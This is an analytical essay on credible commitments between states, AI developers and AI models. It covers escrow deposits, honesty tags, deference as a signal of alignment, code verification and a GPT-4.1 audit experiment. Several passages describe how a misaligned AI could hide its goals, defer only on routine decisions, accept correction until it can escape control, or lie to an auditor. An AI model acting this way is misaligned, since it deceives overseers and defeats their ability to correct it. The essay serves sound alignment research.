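Reassurance is hardest for a state that may soon be too strong for anyone to punish. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) considered what would happen if other governments expected the United States to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, meaning lasting power to get its way against every rival. They doubt that AI will make this possible, but a government that feared for its country's survival might attack first. The United States would then have an interest in proving that it would not use such power to threaten other countries' survival.

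A hypothetical example shows why ordinary costly signals fail here. Suppose the United States gains 10 by avoiding a preventive attack. An aggressive American government would gain another 50 by dominating its rivals later, while a restrained one would not want to dominate them. The table shows what each type of government gains overall if its signal persuades the rivals not to attack.

| Signal | Restrained government | Aggressive government, if it later dominates | Aggressive government, if it holds back |
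|---|---|---|---|
| Spends 8 at the start | 2 | 52 | 2 |
| Makes a public promise that costs 5 to break | 10 | 55 | 10 |
| Deposits 70, which it loses if it dominates | 10 | −10 | 10 |

Sunk costs and installment costs both fail to make intentions credible because an aggressive government has more to gain than a peaceful one from being left alone, so it will accept greater losses to achieve that. A promise would be credible if the penalty for breaking it exceeded 50, but American voters might not punish a leader for dominating foreign rivals, and other countries might no longer be able to.

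Once a government had made the deposit, it would not gain by dominating its rivals, whichever kind of government it was, so the rivals would no longer need to know which kind was in power. They could not learn this from the deposit itself, because both kinds would make it.

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles that affect all these measures. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that AI raises the stakes so much that a penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial later. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. Voters may elect a new government, or the same leaders may become more aggressive once nobody can stop them, so even perfect evidence of present intentions would not be enough.

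They suggest placing resources in escrow, where a third party would hold them and return them only if the United States kept its promise. This raises three difficulties, and they offer a partial answer to each:

- **When to return the deposit.** An aggressive government could wait until it had its money back and then act. The United States might instead keep a large number of AI chips abroad indefinitely and use them remotely, so that the host country could seize them if it broke its word.
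- **How much to deposit.** A sum large enough to deter may be politically impossible, and economic growth could make it insignificant. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts.
- **How to prevent theft.** A state with overwhelming power might take the deposit back by force. If the holder could destroy it at the first sign of aggression, the United States would have to defeat the holder and its rival simultaneously.

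A more drastic approach is to make domination impossible, for instance by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would have to verify both that the known systems refuse and that no secret ones exist. A system that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that others could turn into weapons, or help build a successor that didn't refuse.

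Patell and Guest reply that rivals are unlikely to be certain of the worst. Suppose a rival would attack only if it saw more than a 10% chance of American domination. If it were sure that the United States would gain the necessary power, the United States would have to convince it that the chance of aggressive intent was below 10%. If it saw only a 20% chance of the United States gaining that power, convincing it that the chance of aggressive intent was below 50% would be enough. Several weak measures together might achieve that, such as stronger congressional control over the use of force and rules that make AI systems respect other countries' sovereignty. Some measures could backfire, though. For example, new rules for secret AI weapons might convince a rival that such weapons were close.

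### Offers to an AI that expects a trick

An AI system has even less evidence for judging its developer's offer than a rival government would have for judging another state's, because the developer controls most of what the system sees and remembers. Suppose a company suspects that its model has acquired goals that nobody intended. It offers the model computing time, or money for causes the model favours, in exchange for evidence of those goals. Developers often test models with invented situations, so the model may reasonably suspect that the offer is another test and that the company will not deliver what it promised.

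If the payment is worth 10 to the model and it loses 2 by revealing its goals, it should accept only if it puts the chance that the offer is real above 20%. If it can't tell real offers from fake ones, it should refuse them all once the company makes more than four fake offers for every real one.

Lukas Finnveden proposed three remedies in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*. The simplest is for developers to stop faking this kind of offer. They could still test models with false opportunities to seize power or escape, because these don't resemble an honest negotiation. Finnveden admits that the boundary is vague and discusses two past experiments. He would advise against repeating one in which researchers invited a model to confess, then did nothing for it after it confessed. In the other, Ryan Greenblatt offered Claude a deal to reveal its misalignment. The researchers kept their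 main commitments, although the prompt contained false statements about Claude's training.

His second remedy is an "honesty string", a reserved piece of text that the company would never use alongside a lie. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) develops this into a procedure that uses a pair of tags to mark the start and end of a statement. The company promises never to intentionally deceive a model in the text between the tags.

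Under the draft, the company first trains the model on text that includes internal messages, records of how staff have used the tags, and information about the policy. It must not remove evidence of violations. Further training then teaches the model to recognise the real tags and distrust similar ones. Only designated administrators may use the tags, and software filters them out of everything that customers and other employees send to the model. The company logs each use, and a compliance officer reviews the logs and publishes a quarterly report. Employees may expose violations without fear of retaliation.

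There are two exceptions. The initial training text may contain lies between tags, because people on the internet may have written them. The company may also test a model with tagged lies if the model has to withstand every possible input, but it must first train that model not to trust the tags.

The policy also has to cover conversations without tags. Suppose an experiment convinces a model that a fictional company built it and solemnly promised to be honest, and the promise turns out to be false. A model that learned of this might wonder whether the real policy was also an experiment. Forethought therefore proposes that developers either make sure a model understands the real policy or never make it a false offer of cooperation.

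A dishonest company gives up little at first by adopting the tags, but it risks more later if an employee exposes a lie or if future models read about one and refuse its offers. An honest company that hopes to make many deals has more to lose from being caught in a lie than one that wants to cheat a single model and never bargain again.

A digital signature could be safer than a secret or filtered phrase because only someone with the right key could produce it. But Finnveden knows of no signature scheme that a language model could check without outside software, which the company could tamper with.

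### Whether a developer could fake the whole policy

A company that controls a model's training could fake the policy, the public discussion of it and years of satisfactory reports. Finnveden and Forethought both reply that companies should announce their policies early, so that many independent people discuss them online. A capable enough model might recognise that these discussions are real, or conclude that faking so much consistent material would be too much trouble for the company.

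This reply depends on a model's ability to tell real situations from tests, which lets it recognise an honest offer but also makes evaluations unreliable. Developers would like a model that mistakes their tests for real situations and also believes their promises, but it may be hard to have both.

A further objection is that if a company can make a fake offer that looks exactly like an honest one, a selfish company will always choose the fake, because it gets the same cooperation for less money. A model that understands this will believe neither offer. This argument holds only if perfect fakes are possible and cheap, and if nobody else ever finds out. A suspicious model could ask for evidence that the company can't easily fake, such as a conversation with an outsider whose writing style the model knows well. The company must also consider later models, which may learn how it treated earlier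 ones.

Finnveden's third remedy is for the company to promise compensation to any AI that suffers by helping people, especially if people had deceived it. A model that believed this promise could cooperate even in a situation that might be fake, because it would expect compensation either way. The company might not discover the help for years, so it would store the model and the relevant records until better investigators, probably AI systems, could work out what the model was owed.

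A dishonest company could also make this promise, because it would not have to keep it until far in the future. Storing the records is more credible, but it costs little. The promise would also be worth nothing to a model that cares only about the coming year, and no company could fully compensate a model for giving up a good chance of taking over the world.

### Accepting correction as a sign of good intentions

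An AI system may also need to convince people that its goals are harmless. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, noted that a misaligned system loses more from human correction. When a person replaces an AI's preferred action with another, the AI loses little if it wants nearly the same things as the person, but may lose a lot if its goals are very different. An AI's willingness to ask for human decisions might therefore show that its goals are close to ours, much as a degree can show ability if less able students find it harder to earn.

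Suppose an AI gains trust worth 5 to it each time it asks a human to decide. If an aligned AI loses 1 by being corrected and a misaligned AI loses 8, only the aligned one will ask. But these losses vary from one decision to another. A misaligned AI that faces 90 routine decisions and 10 important ones can ask about all the routine ones, where it has no objection to the human choice, and make the important ones alone. It will then look more deferential than an aligned AI that asks about 50 decisions, some routine and some important.

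Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raised this objection themselves and replied that a better system could consider what the AI asks about as well as how often. The supervisor would have to know which decisions a misaligned AI would most want to keep for itself, which depends on the goals she is trying to discover. She could avoid this problem by choosing decisions at random and watching whether the AI accepts her corrections.

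An AI that expects to escape human control later may accept every correction until then, just as an aggressive state would incur sunk costs to be left alone while it grew stronger. Accepting a correction is therefore most useful as a signal when the correction would permanently take away something that a misaligned AI needs.

### Showing the code

Software seems to have an advantage over governments here because a program can be copied, unlike a government's leaders. One program can give another a copy of its code, and the recipient could run it in isolation to see how it responds to different situations, including opportunities to cheat.

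The difficulty is proving that the copy matches the program actually running. The recipient can compare the copy's behaviour with the original's, or inspect the original's logs. But a program that will cheat only once may behave exactly like an honest copy until it does.

Proof that one program is running doesn't show that nothing else is. Suppose a computer can do 100 units of work per second and the honest program needs 60. An observer could require the computer to spend the other 40 on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, leaving no capacity for a secret program. This fails if the owner has a faster way to solve the puzzles or has another computer. The observer would have to know what hardware the owner has, and undeclared data centres pose the same problem.

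Two agents might instead build a third one together, in a place that both can watch, to carry out their agreement. Both could then be confident about the new agent's code, but either could still secretly act against the agreement.

With language models, people also can't yet reliably read intentions from the code or from the billions of numbers a model learns in training. As Patell and Guest noted, anyone with access to those numbers can cheaply undo training that makes a model refuse requests. An inspection would therefore have to show that nobody had altered the model afterwards.

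### Checking an agent's reasons

An easier approach is for an agent to give reasons that another agent can check. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) tested this with two copies of GPT-4.1, one acting as a trader and the other as a risk manager. The trader proposed a deal and could add a short explanation and specific claims about the deal's purpose and risk. The manager sometimes audited these claims before deciding whether to approve it.

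The claims greatly increased approval of borderline deals that were in fact within the limits. Without claims, the manager approved about 9% of these deals when it never audited and none when it always did. With claims, it approved more than 96% however often it audited. Part of this gap arose because the rules required the manager to reject most ambiguous proposals that lacked claims.

Bańka and Chudziak conclude that the threat of an audit kept the trader honest, but their own numbers suggest otherwise. By their formula, if we ignore the small cost of writing explanations, lying doesn't pay when

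chance of detection ≥ gain from a bad deal / (gain + loss if caught).

The table applies this to the three sets of incentives they tested. The manager audited 30% of proposals in each, so it could detect at most 30% of lies.

| Gain from a bad deal | Loss if caught | Detection needed to deter lying | Approved deals that broke the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
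| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |

In the last two rows, a trader that cared only about its payoff should have lied, yet almost none of the deals the manager approved were bad. GPT-4.1 seems to have been mostly honest for some other reason, perhaps its training. The experiment therefore can't show how well audits would restrain a model that was willing to lie.

The audits also had an advantage that real observers lack. One claim the manager could check was the trader's purpose, such as reducing a risk or speculating. The simulation had assigned that purpose in advance and recorded it, so an audit only required looking it up.
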